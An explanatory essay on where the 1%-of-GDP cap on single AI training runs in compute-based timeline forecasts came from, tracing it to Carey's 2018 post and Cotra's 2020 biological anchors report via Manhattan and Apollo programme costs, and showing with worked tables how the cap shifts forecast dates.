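# The one-percent-of-GDP cap on AI training spending: where it came from and how much it moves forecasts

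## What a spending cap does in an AI timeline model

In forecasts of advanced AI, a spending cap is a limit on how much anyone would pay for the computation to train a single AI model. Forecasters usually state the limit as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), often about 1%. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which she wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Several later models borrowed from it.

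Readers of such a forecast need to know where the 1% figure came from, what it is 1% of, and how many years the forecast date moves when a modeller picks a different number. The answers depend on how the models work.

### From computation to a date

Developers make a modern AI model by training a program, which works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts itself as it goes. A training run is one continuous use of computing hardware to produce one model. Forecasters count its training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

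A compute-based timeline model estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and how likely it is that someone can afford that much compute in a given year. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, described these two parts in a 2022 visual guide to Cotra's report.

Cotra's report defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, she made this concrete as economic growth ten times faster than today's, which would cut the economy's doubling time from about 25 years to two and a half. Her model forecasts when someone could afford to train a single model that would bring about this change if people ran copies of it everywhere, and she uses that date as a proxy for TAI's arrival. TAI could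 come sooner if, for instance, a collection of cheaper specialised models had the same effect, or later if the money were available but the training data were not.

Earlier forecasters also assumed a budget, but it was small and fixed. Cotra told AXRP about a 1990s tradition, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, of expecting human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. The predicted dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because these forecasters counted the cost of a computer that could run a brain-like program but underestimated the cost of finding that program through training. Training may be so expensive that only a large company or a government could pay for it, in which case forecasters also have to estimate the buyer's budget.

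Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, which extends Cotra's framework, writes the affordability half as a product:

**affordable effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve, and algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that efficiency gain, so if one FLOP with 2025 software achieves what ten achieved with 2020 software, it counts as ten. Cotra instead treats the gain as a fall in the compute that TAI requires, which produces the same date.

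Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. If each term doubles in a given period, effective compute rises eightfold, and it still rises fourfold if the model holds one term constant.

The last step is to find when the falling cost of the training run meets the amount AI labs can spend. Holden Karnofsky describes the forecast date this way in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers. He wrote that at 2021 prices, training a model ten times the size of the human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Even a lab with $1 trillion to spend would have to wait for better hardware and algorithms to cut that cost by a factor of a million.

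No one knows the required amount with any precision. Cotra told AXRP that her estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Her model therefore assigns each year a probability equal to the share of that range that someone could afford by then. A hundredfold increase in the budget covers only two of the 22 orders of magnitude.

Models that don't rely on comparisons with the brain can have the same structure. In May 2023, researchers at Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that extrapolates the required compute from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI models improve with size and data. It also has inputs for algorithmic progress and investment, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares those inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament.

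### Why the dollar term needs a ceiling

The size of the economy limits training spending, since the money has to come out of somebody's income, but it doesn't limit FLOP per dollar or algorithmic efficiency, which are ratios. Physics presumably limits both, but only at much higher levels. Cotra, for example, let the price of computation fall by six orders of magnitude before it levelled off.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million, and calculated that on this trend the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If this rate continued, a single training run would cost more than the world's annual output by about 2041, assuming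 that output starts at $100 trillion and grows 3% a year. A model that forecasts to 2100 therefore has to assume that spending growth slows at some point.

The usual repair is to let spending grow exponentially until it reaches a fixed share of output and then hold it at that share:

**spending in year t = the smaller of S × 2^(t/d) and c × Y × (1 + g)^t**

Here S is the cost of the largest run at the start, d is the number of years spending takes to double, c is the cap as a share of output, Y is output at the start and g is the yearly growth rate of output. The cap is binding, meaning that it changes the result, once the second expression is smaller than the first. A modeller can smooth the transition so that spending approaches the cap gradually, but this makes little difference long after the point where the cap would start to bind.

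In an invented example, a country's output is $10 trillion and grows 2% a year. Its largest training run costs $1 billion in year 0, and that spending doubles every year until it reaches the cap of 1% of output. FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two years, so together they double effective compute every year.

| Year | Spending without a cap ($bn) | Spending with the cap ($bn) | Effective compute without a cap (year 0 = 1) | Effective compute with the cap (year 0 = 1) |
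|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 256 | 117 | 65,536 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 122 | 1.05 million | 125,000 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 127 | 16.8 million | 519,000 |

Spending reaches the cap late in year 6. Effective compute grows by a factor of 4 a year until then and by a factor of 2.04 a year afterwards. Chips and algorithms keep improving, but spending can now grow only as fast as the economy, at 2% a year.

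If TAI needs a million times the effective compute of the year-0 run, the country could afford it after 10 years without a cap and after about 13 years with one. If TAI needs only a thousand times the year-0 compute, the country could afford it after 5 years in both cases, because spending would not yet have reached the cap.

Doubling the cap to 2% brings the million-fold target forward by slightly less than one year. While the cap binds, doubling the budget has the same effect as waiting for technical progress to double effective compute, which takes about a year in this example. If chips and algorithms together took three years to double effective compute, doubling a binding cap would bring the target forward by nearly three years. In the original example, a 10% cap would bring the target forward by about three years. Raising the cap further would make no difference, because the country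 would reach the target before spending reached the cap.

Published models show the same slowdown. Davidson notes in his Open Philanthropy report that spending in Cotra's model grows only 3% a year after it reaches roughly $200 billion. In his own simplified calculation, effective compute in the largest run first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of five) and later by about 0.4 (a factor of two and a half). The supply of chips causes the slowdown in that calculation. Developers can raise spending quickly for a while by using a larger fraction of the world's AI chips for one run, but that fraction has a limit.

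A cap set as a share of GDP can also become large in dollars as the economy grows. The invented country's economy grows at 2% a year regardless of what its AI models can do. In Davidson's full model, however, AI can raise GDP before AI reaches human level, and the training budget rises with GDP. If economic growth goes from 3% to 7% a year, growth in training spending also increases by four percentage points.

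### Run cost, cluster price and yearly capex

"Spending on AI" can mean several amounts that differ by factors of ten or more, so a cap means little unless the reader knows which one it limits.

The smallest is the amortised cost of one run. Hardware outlasts the run and keeps part of its value, so the run should bear only the value that the hardware loses in the meantime. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value at the pace at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after one year. Their approximation is:

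**amortised hardware cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × years of use × 0.32**

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of ten. A run that occupies a new cluster for three months therefore costs about 8% of the cluster's price, plus electricity. Developers who rent pay more. When Cottier and colleagues repeated their estimates with cloud providers' public prices, the costs were about twice as high on average. They think this overstates what the leading developers pay, since most own their hardware or have private agreements.

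The purchase price of the cluster is far larger than the amortised cost of the training run. For GPT-4, they estimate $800 million against $40 million. Across the models they studied, the purchase price was 10 to 100 times the amortised cost, depending on when the run took place and how long it lasted. They think amortised cost better reflects the economics of training and using models over time, while purchase price better reflects how much capital a developer must raise and risk.

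The gap between a run's amortised cost and the price of its cluster can affect a spending cap more than the choice of percentage does. In the invented country, 1% of GDP was $100 billion in year 0. If the cap limits the amortised cost of a run, then at GPT-4's ratio somebody must own a cluster worth $2 trillion, a fifth of the country's yearly output. If it limits the price of the cluster, the most expensive run costs $5 billion, and reaching the million-fold target takes about 17 years instead of about 13. Cotra's spending term refers to the compute of the final run, so amortised or rental cost is the closer match.

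The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues assume that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments bring the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they examined in detail, pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total amortised cost.

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. One company's capex can pay for several clusters, and those clusters also run experiments and answer users' requests. A March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is titled "Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending", and research and development is only one use of the hardware. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report connects the industry's spending to a single run by multiplying worldwide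 spending on compute by the fraction of the world's compute that the largest run uses. Without that fraction, a forecast of total investment gives little information about the largest run.

Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* introduces a model of AI's effects on the economy. The model predicts that investment in the global supply of compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, roughly fifty times the level at the time of the announcement. This can be consistent with a 1% cap on the largest training run, because the 10% covers every chip bought for any purpose. If the largest run accounted for a tenth of that spending, it would come to 1% of world GDP.

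The percentage also compares two different kinds of quantity, since GDP is measured in dollars per year and a training run is a single purchase measured in dollars. "One percent of GDP" for a run therefore means 1% of one year's output, or what the economy produces in about three and a half days. That amount is 4% of output during a three-month run, or 0.2% of output per year if the buyer spreads the payment over five years. A government programme that takes 1% of GDP every year for four years costs about four times as much as a run that reaches a 1% cap.

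## Before 2020: the Manhattan and Apollo programmes as a measure of the possible

Forecasters began to ask how long anyone could pay for ever larger training runs after OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed how fast the runs were growing. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go.

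Better chips accounted for only part of this growth. Most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to limit this eventually but thought the limit was far off, since the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It thought the trend could last several more years and named no ceiling for a single run.

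### The 2018 debate over who could pay

Two months later, Ryan Carey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a ceiling for spending in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts. He started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

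To set the ceiling, he looked at the richest likely buyer, the US government. He wrote that it had spent 1% of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% on NASA during the Apollo programme. He supposed that it could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one AI experiment, which is 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. On his figures, the trend would reach that ceiling in five to six years, by 2023 or 2024. His formula has a small error. It treats 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this would bring the date forward by four to six months.

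Carey set a separate limit of $20 billion for private companies, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper than he assumed, the trend could continue for another three or four years. He therefore concluded that it had to end within ten years.

The exact percentage hardly mattered for this purpose, because costs were rising so fast that a ceiling of 0.4% of GDP instead of 1% would have ended the trend only about six months earlier. It matters more in a model where spending stays at the cap for decades.

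Carey also compared the compute the trend would reach with estimates of what human-level AI might need. On the median estimate he used, simulating a human brain for eighteen years would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend would pass this within three and a half years, before the cost exceeded what even a private company could spend. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP, more than the trend could reach under any of his spending limits.

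Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, accepted Carey's conclusion that the trend would meet physical and financial limits within the decade. He saw the trend as grounds for pessimism, because if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised and the growth was harder to sustain. He allowed that the OpenAI data could justify an earlier forecast for human-level AI, for instance five years away instead of ten, if some known amount of compute were nearly sufficient for it. But he doubted anyone could make a convincing case for such an amount. He gave no spending limit, GDP share or date of his own.

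*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, predicted that companies the size of Google and Amazon would sustain the trend for at most another two and a half years, until late 2021. Even that was probably too long, because more money for AI would have to come out of other research budgets.

The trend ended well before spending reached any of these ceilings. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, when a 3.4-month doubling time would have produced more than ten. Even in 2023, GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million was one five-hundredth of Carey's limit for private companies. Carey had described his ceilings as upper bounds and said that the trend might stop sooner.

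Two years before Cotra's report, Carey proposed 1% of GDP as the limit on spending for one AI experiment and justified it with the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. This doesn't show that Cotra took the figure from him. Independently of the 1% figure, Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) used the same two programmes to estimate the budget of a government "sprint" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. Their estimate was 0.4% of GDP.

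### What the two programmes cost

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the two programmes for members of Congress who were considering a similar effort on energy. The table combines its figures with a later reconstruction of Apollo's accounts and GDP data. All dollar amounts are unadjusted for inflation.

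| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1942–46 (5 fiscal years) | 1960–73 (14 fiscal years) |
| Total cost | $2.2bn | $25.8bn |
| Cost in the peak year | about $0.9bn | $3.4bn |
| Peak-year cost as a share of that year's GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | 1.0% (1945 GDP) | 3.2% (1966 GDP) |

The two programmes took the same share of GDP in their most expensive years. Apollo's total cost was about three times as large relative to the economy because it lasted much longer.

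Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a lower total of $1.89 billion because it leaves out spending in 1946. Moneyzine's *How much did the Manhattan Project cost?* puts US GDP at $224.4 billion in 1944 and $228 billion in 1945. The project's total cost was therefore between 0.8% and 1.0% of one year's GDP, depending on whether 1946 is included.

The sources also disagree about the peak year, which the Congressional Research Service gives as 1946 and Brookings as 1944. The earlier date is more plausible, even by the Congressional Research Service's own figures, which put peak-year spending at 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal outlays. Together these imply total federal spending of about 40% of GDP, which fits the height of the war much better than the first year of peace. The $0.9 billion in the table is 0.4% of 1944 GDP.

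Apollo's cost depends on how it is counted. The Congressional Research Service uses a total of $19.4 billion. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier calculated $25.8 billion from NASA's budget submissions, within 1.6% of the total that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. About $20.6 billion of this went directly on spacecraft, rockets and their development and operation. The rest paid for buildings, salaries, overheads and the tracking network. Including the robotic Moon probes and the Gemini flights that prepared for Apollo brings the total to $28 billion.

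Dreier warns against a NASA table that both Carey and the Congressional Research Service relied on. It shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, for example, although the rocket first flew in 1961. Dreier's correction raises Apollo's total by a third but hardly changes its share of GDP in the peak year. For 1966, when US GDP was $815 billion, the Congressional Research Service counts $3.0 billion for Apollo and Dreier counts $3.3 billion, both about 0.4% of GDP.

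Dreier also scaled each year's spending by the size of the economy in that year and converted the sum to 2019 terms. On this basis Apollo cost $641 billion, or about 3% of 2019 US GDP of roughly $21 trillion. This is close to the 3.2% in the table, which is the whole cost divided by a single year's GDP.

### Why the published percentages differ

Levin and Maas put each programme's spending at 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. They scale that share to the US economy of 2020 and get about $80 billion a year.

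Carey's 0.5% is also a share of one year's GDP, but it covers NASA's other research as well as Apollo. He divided NASA's $4.5 billion for 1966 by GDP of $815 billion, which gives 0.55%. The $4.5 billion is too low for NASA as a whole because, as Dreier points out, it leaves out the accounts for construction and administration. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, put all of NASA at about 0.8% of GDP at the peak.

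The figures of 0.9% or "nearly 1%" for the Manhattan Project come from dividing the cost of the whole programme by one year's GDP, since two billion dollars is 0.9% of 1945 GDP. Carey took his 1% from a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who compared the project's three-year cost with 1945 GDP, but in a footnote he described the 1% as peak spending. Spending in the peak year was less than half that share of GDP.

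His two figures therefore measure different things, which makes the Manhattan Project look like twice as large a commitment as Apollo. In their peak years, both programmes took 0.4% of GDP. Over the whole programme, the figure was about 1% for the Manhattan Project and between 2% and 3% for Apollo, depending on the accounts used.

Neither programme took 1% of GDP in a single year, but the Manhattan Project comes to about 1% of two other totals, which makes the figure easy to misread. The project took 1.0% of federal outlays in its peak year, compared with 2.2% for Apollo. Its $2 billion cost was also a little under 1% of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the Second World War, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

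Federal research on energy technology cost more than Apollo in total but took a much smaller share of GDP at its peak. From 1974 to 2008 it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with the $98 billion that the Congressional Research Service gives for Apollo. That spending was spread over 35 years and peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of Apollo's peak share.

### Whether the programmes reached a limit

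A government may be willing to spend more on a project than it ends up spending. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final bill was fifteen times as large. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the project. Nothing in this history suggests that spending stopped at 1% of a year's GDP because the government refused to go further. As evidence of willingness to spend, the figure is closer to a minimum than a maximum, though only for a country fighting a world war.

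Apollo had to win its funding from Congress publicly, so its budget might be better evidence of a political limit. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and proved unsustainable. But the same page says an early peak is normal for a development project, because costs fall once engineers have designed and built the hardware. The decline after 1966 is therefore weak evidence that the country had reached the most it would pay.

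A programme may also be unable to use more money. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have devoted 4% or even 40% of its GDP to the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature for anyone to divide the problem into engineering tasks. By 1942 physicists could do so, and more money could speed up the work. Spending on a past programme reflects both how much the state was willing to pay and how much its engineers could use. A compute-based forecast treats these limits separately, and the cap represents only willingness to pay.

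Both programmes also had political advantages that a training run may lack. The Congressional Research Service points to a perceived foreign threat and a single clear goal, and notes that the government was the customer. It cautions against using the two programmes as a guide to energy research, whose results have to sell on the market. The same caution applies to a company that trains an AI model to sell access to it. How much it can spend depends on the revenue it expects, and neither programme is evidence about that revenue.

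### Railways and highways

Infrastructure that earns money can attract larger sums. In *The Scale of Large Projects*, Olson (2018) lists the first American transcontinental railroad, begun in 1863, at about $30 billion. He scaled this rough estimate by GDP per person, so it can be converted to an approximate share of the economy. At 2018 output of about $63,000 per person, $30 billion is what about 480,000 people produce in a year. The United States had 31 million people in 1860 and 39 million in 1870, so the railroad cost roughly 1.2% to 1.5% of one year's output. The country's whole railway network cost far more than this single line.

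Olson estimates that the Interstate Highway System cost $500 billion, adjusted for inflation. That would be 2.5% of a $20 trillion economy. The economy that paid for it over several decades was smaller, so the share was larger.

These cases are a poor guide to the limit for one training run. Many companies built the railways, so a country's total investment in them is closer to the yearly capital spending of the whole AI industry than to the cost of any one run. Each company raised money from investors who expected fares and freight charges to repay them, and a railway line can earn this income for decades. AI chips also earn money after a training run ends, but they lose more than a quarter of their value each year, so their owner has much less time to recover the cost.

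### What each count implies for a single training run

In a $20 trillion economy, about the size of the US economy when Carey wrote, the different ways of counting give very different caps.

| Assumption about the run | Share of one year's GDP | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| It costs as much as either programme did in its peak year | 0.4% | $80bn |
| It costs as much as the whole Manhattan Project | 1.0% | $190bn |
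| It costs as much as the whole Apollo programme | 3.2% | $630bn |
| It uses, for three months, new chips that cost as much as the whole Manhattan Project | 0.08% | $15bn |
| It uses, for three months, new chips that cost as much as the whole Apollo programme | 0.25% | $50bn |

The last two rows show the amortised cost, which for a three-month run on new hardware is about 8% of the purchase price. Both are calculated as if the government bought all the chips shortly before the run. If it spread the purchases over Apollo's fourteen years, most of the chips would be nearly worthless by the end.

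The highest figure in the table is about forty times the lowest, although all of them come from the same two programmes. The peak-year share is the natural choice if the buyer has to pay for the run out of one year's budget. The whole-programme share fits better if the buyer can spread the payments over several years, since a run is a single purchase. By that measure, Carey's 1% cap allows one AI experiment to cost as large a share of GDP as the entire Manhattan Project. The cap is also two and a half times the share that either programme took in its most expensive year.

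A whole programme's share of GDP still overstates what could be spent on the final training run, because the programme also has to pay for staff and experiments. If a government rented its compute and divided its budget as the AI developers did in the estimates by Cottier and colleagues, the final run would receive between an eighth and three-fifths of the money. A programme as large as the Manhattan Project could then spend $25 billion to $115 billion on that run, or about 0.1% to 0.6% of GDP.

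Assuming peak-year spending in every year can also produce a larger total than the Manhattan Project reached. Levin and Maas suggest that a sprint to AGI might last from three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, to eight years, like Apollo. A government that spent 0.4% of GDP in each of those years would spend a total of 1.4% to 3.2% of one year's GDP. The Manhattan Project's total was lower because it spent at its peak rate only briefly.

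## How the 2020 biological anchors report set the cap at 1%

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) also bases its cap on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, but gives them larger shares of GDP than the accounts above support. Cotra released the report as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. It grew out of discussions with the technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though she describes the conclusions as her own.

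Her spending forecast combines the cost of the largest training run in 2025, the rate at which that cost grows, and a ceiling on it. She based the starting cost and growth rate on what technology companies could afford, and the ceiling on the two government programmes. All amounts are in 2020 dollars.

### From $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Rose Hadshar quotes her reasons at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. To reach that figure, spending would have to double about every six months, which Cotra thought was consistent with the recent pace of growth and the resources of companies such as Google. She also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning, the method behind modern AI models, for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced little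 more than promising research.

Published models probably understated what companies were already spending. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra guessed that some unreleased or proprietary model had used two to eight times as much, at a cost of $2 million to $8 million. She thought it quite likely that a run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. From there, spending would have needed to double only every 13 months to reach $1 billion by the end of 2025. Hadshar gives Cotra's more conservative forecast for 2025 as $300 million.

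Cotra estimated what a company would pay for training in 2040 and used that to calculate how fast spending would grow after 2025. She imagined a company that had already paid for a $1 billion run and saw a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Such a company could spend tens of billions of dollars fairly quickly if a few of its leaders agreed.

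The large technology companies had market values of close to $1 trillion, about ten times their cash. Cotra thought that a company might also be able to borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project like this, or $100 billion to $500 billion. She expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy over the following 20 years if AI kept improving, and concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040.

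Cotra guessed that the whole project, including salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run. She settled on $100 billion for the final run. The later estimates by Cottier and colleagues imply a similar ratio of roughly 2 to 8.

That figure is optimistic for a company of the size she started from. With $100 billion in cash and another $100 billion borrowed, a company could afford a $100 billion run only if the rest of the project cost no more than the run. If it borrowed $500 billion instead, it could afford the run even if the whole project cost six times as much as the run. Cotra's estimate therefore requires heavy borrowing, a cheap project or companies that grow considerably before 2040.

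Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra described this as a doubling time of about two years, and Epoch AI's visual guide, on which she gave detailed feedback, also uses two years. Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the input to Cotra's model. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison and agreed that it made sense to treat 2.5 years as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. The two values lead to noticeably different dates for reaching the cap.

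Other forecasters expected much slower growth. Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median "superforecaster", a participant with a strong record on earlier questions, predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' predictions for 2050 implied that spending would double every 8.4 years. If that continued, the largest run would cost about $17 billion in 2100, too little for a 1% cap to matter.

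Many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They pointed out that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that large language models were running short of training data, and that technology companies were cutting costs. Those who forecast higher spending reasoned more as Cotra did, from company budgets and the cost of past megaprojects. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run had passed the $35 million that the superforecasters expected for 2024. Cotra's $1 billion was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate.

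### When spending meets the ceiling

Cotra capped spending on the largest training run at 1% of frontier GDP, her term for the GDP of the largest national economy. She expected this spending eventually to grow only as fast as frontier GDP, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year, close to the US average over the previous few decades.

If spending stops abruptly at the ceiling, the largest run costs whichever of these is smaller:

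**E = $1 billion × 2^((year − 2025) / doubling time)**

**C = 1% × $21 trillion × 1.03^(year − 2020)**

E is the cost if spending keeps doubling, C is the cap, and $21 trillion is roughly US GDP in 2020. A simple formula for a gradual slowdown is:

**spending = E × C / (E + C)**

This stays close to E while the run is small compared with the cap, and close to C once E is much larger than the cap. The table shows the results in billions of 2020 dollars.

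| Year | Cap (1% of frontier GDP) | Two-year doubling, abrupt stop | Two-year doubling, gradual slowdown | 2.5-year doubling, abrupt stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 243 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 282 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2035 | 327 | 32 | 29 | 16 |
| 2040 | 379 | 181 | 123 | 64 |
| 2045 | 440 | 440 | 308 | 256 |
| 2050 | 510 | 510 | 469 | 510 |

If spending doubles every two years until it hits the cap, it gets there in 2042, when the cap is about $410 billion. If it doubles every 2.5 years, it gets there in 2047, at about $470 billion. The gradual version has no date at which spending reaches the cap. Its spending is half the cap in 2042 and is still growing by almost 6% a year in 2050. Of the three, this version comes closest to Cotra's own estimate of $100 billion for 2040.

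None of these versions has spending slow to the rate of GDP growth as early as 2035. If spending doubles every two years, the largest run costs about $32 billion in 2035, a tenth of the cap. Spending would have to double every 14 months from 2025 to reach the cap by then. If growth instead slowed to 3% a year in 2035, before spending reached the cap, the largest run would cost $37 billion in 2040, well short of Cotra's $100 billion. An account of her forecast in which spending slows to the rate of GDP growth in 2035 must therefore assume faster doubling or lower spending than she did.

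The cap's dollar value also depends on the year. Davidson puts the cap in Cotra's model at roughly $200 billion, which is close to 1% of US GDP in 2020. By 2042 the cap would have grown to about twice that. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) follows Cotra in treating 1% of GDP as an important threshold but fixes it at $233 billion, based on US GDP in 2021. Spending that doubled every two years would pass $233 billion late in 2040, more than a year before it reached the growing cap.

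### From the two programmes to 1%

Cotra put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the cost of Apollo at about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Based on these figures, she assumed that a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She gives no calculation in that passage to show how she got from those figures to 1%.

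Both of Cotra's percentages look too high. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.0% of a year's GDP in total. Her figure of 1.7% would imply a GDP of about $130 billion, far below actual wartime GDP. Apollo's spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP a year, so four years of it would total at most about 1.6%. Her figure of 3.6% averages 0.9% a year, which is closer to the peak share that Berg and Ho give for all of NASA.

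A more serious problem, which also affects Carey's cap, is that the final training run gets only part of a project's budget. Cotra's ratio of project cost to run cost implies that a run costing 1% of GDP would belong to a project costing 2% to 10% of GDP. Even the low end of that range is more than her figure for the Manhattan Project, and the high end is almost three times her figure for Apollo.

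The same ratio gives the share of GDP that each programme could have spent on a final run:

| Size of the whole project | Share of a year's GDP | Share left for the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, Cotra's figure | 1.7% | 0.17% to 0.85% |
| Apollo's four peak years, Cotra's figure | 3.6% | 0.36% to 1.8% |
| Manhattan Project, share of 1945 GDP | 1.0% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Apollo's four peak years at 0.4% a year | 1.6% | 0.16% to 0.8% |

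Only Cotra's figure for Apollo is high enough to allow a run that costs 1% of GDP, and only if the rest of the project is fairly cheap. One could defend her figure by arguing that spending on salaries and small experiments grows more slowly than the cost of the final run, so the run takes a larger share of the budget in very large projects. One could also count spending over all fourteen years of Apollo, though chips would not last that long.

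The length of the programmes also matters because the cost of a training run is hard to spread over several years. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost an average of 0.34% of GDP a year. A government spending at that rate would need about three years to pay for a run at the cap, even if it spent nothing on staff or experiments. It couldn't simply stockpile chips, because they lose value too quickly, and it couldn't easily stretch out the run either. Some of the tournament's forecasters noted a general agreement that experiments longer than a few months are unwise, and thought this might limit the cost of a single run.

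Borrowing solves part of this problem. A buyer with good credit can get the hardware at once and repay the money over several years, and a developer can rent compute from someone who has already borrowed to build it. Cotra's estimate for 2040 relies on a company borrowing against its market value, which would let it put several years of income into one large purchase. But how much a company can borrow depends on its lenders, whereas the two programmes didn't have to persuade any lenders.

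### Who would spend 1% of GDP

Cotra's evidence about companies supports a much lower cap than her evidence about governments. Her $100 billion training run in 2040 would cost 0.26% of frontier GDP that year. Spending would reach 1% only if companies kept growing faster than the economy after 2040, or if a government took over as the buyer.

Berg and Ho define an AI "Manhattan Project" as one that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's computing resources, and that invests a share of GDP in compute similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo programme at its peak. This share covers all of the project's compute, so its largest training run would cost less. If spending at this level requires a government to organise and pool resources, the two programmes are weak evidence about a company acting alone.

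A reader of Cotra's draft raised the same question and reached a figure close to hers. The reader thought a company such as Alphabet could put a much larger fraction of its resources into transformative AI than a government could, because it has no army or welfare system to fund. But Alphabet also has far fewer resources than a whole economy. The reader guessed that these two differences roughly cancel out, leaving about 1% of GDP for a megaproject.

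Spending 1% of GDP on compute for a single training run requires a very large company or a very large commitment. A company with yearly revenue equal to 2% of GDP would have to spend half a year's revenue on the run. By Cotra's ratio of project cost to run cost, the whole project would cost one to five years' revenue.

Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute but was writing in a personal capacity, thought the precedents gave an upper bound rather than a median. She accepted that a huge national effort was possible, but noted that governments might never get involved and that a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. She agreed that the limit was unlikely to exceed 1% and said her median guess would be lower, but gave no number. She made the same criticism of Cotra's assumption that a company would clearly see the chance to build a transformative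 model.

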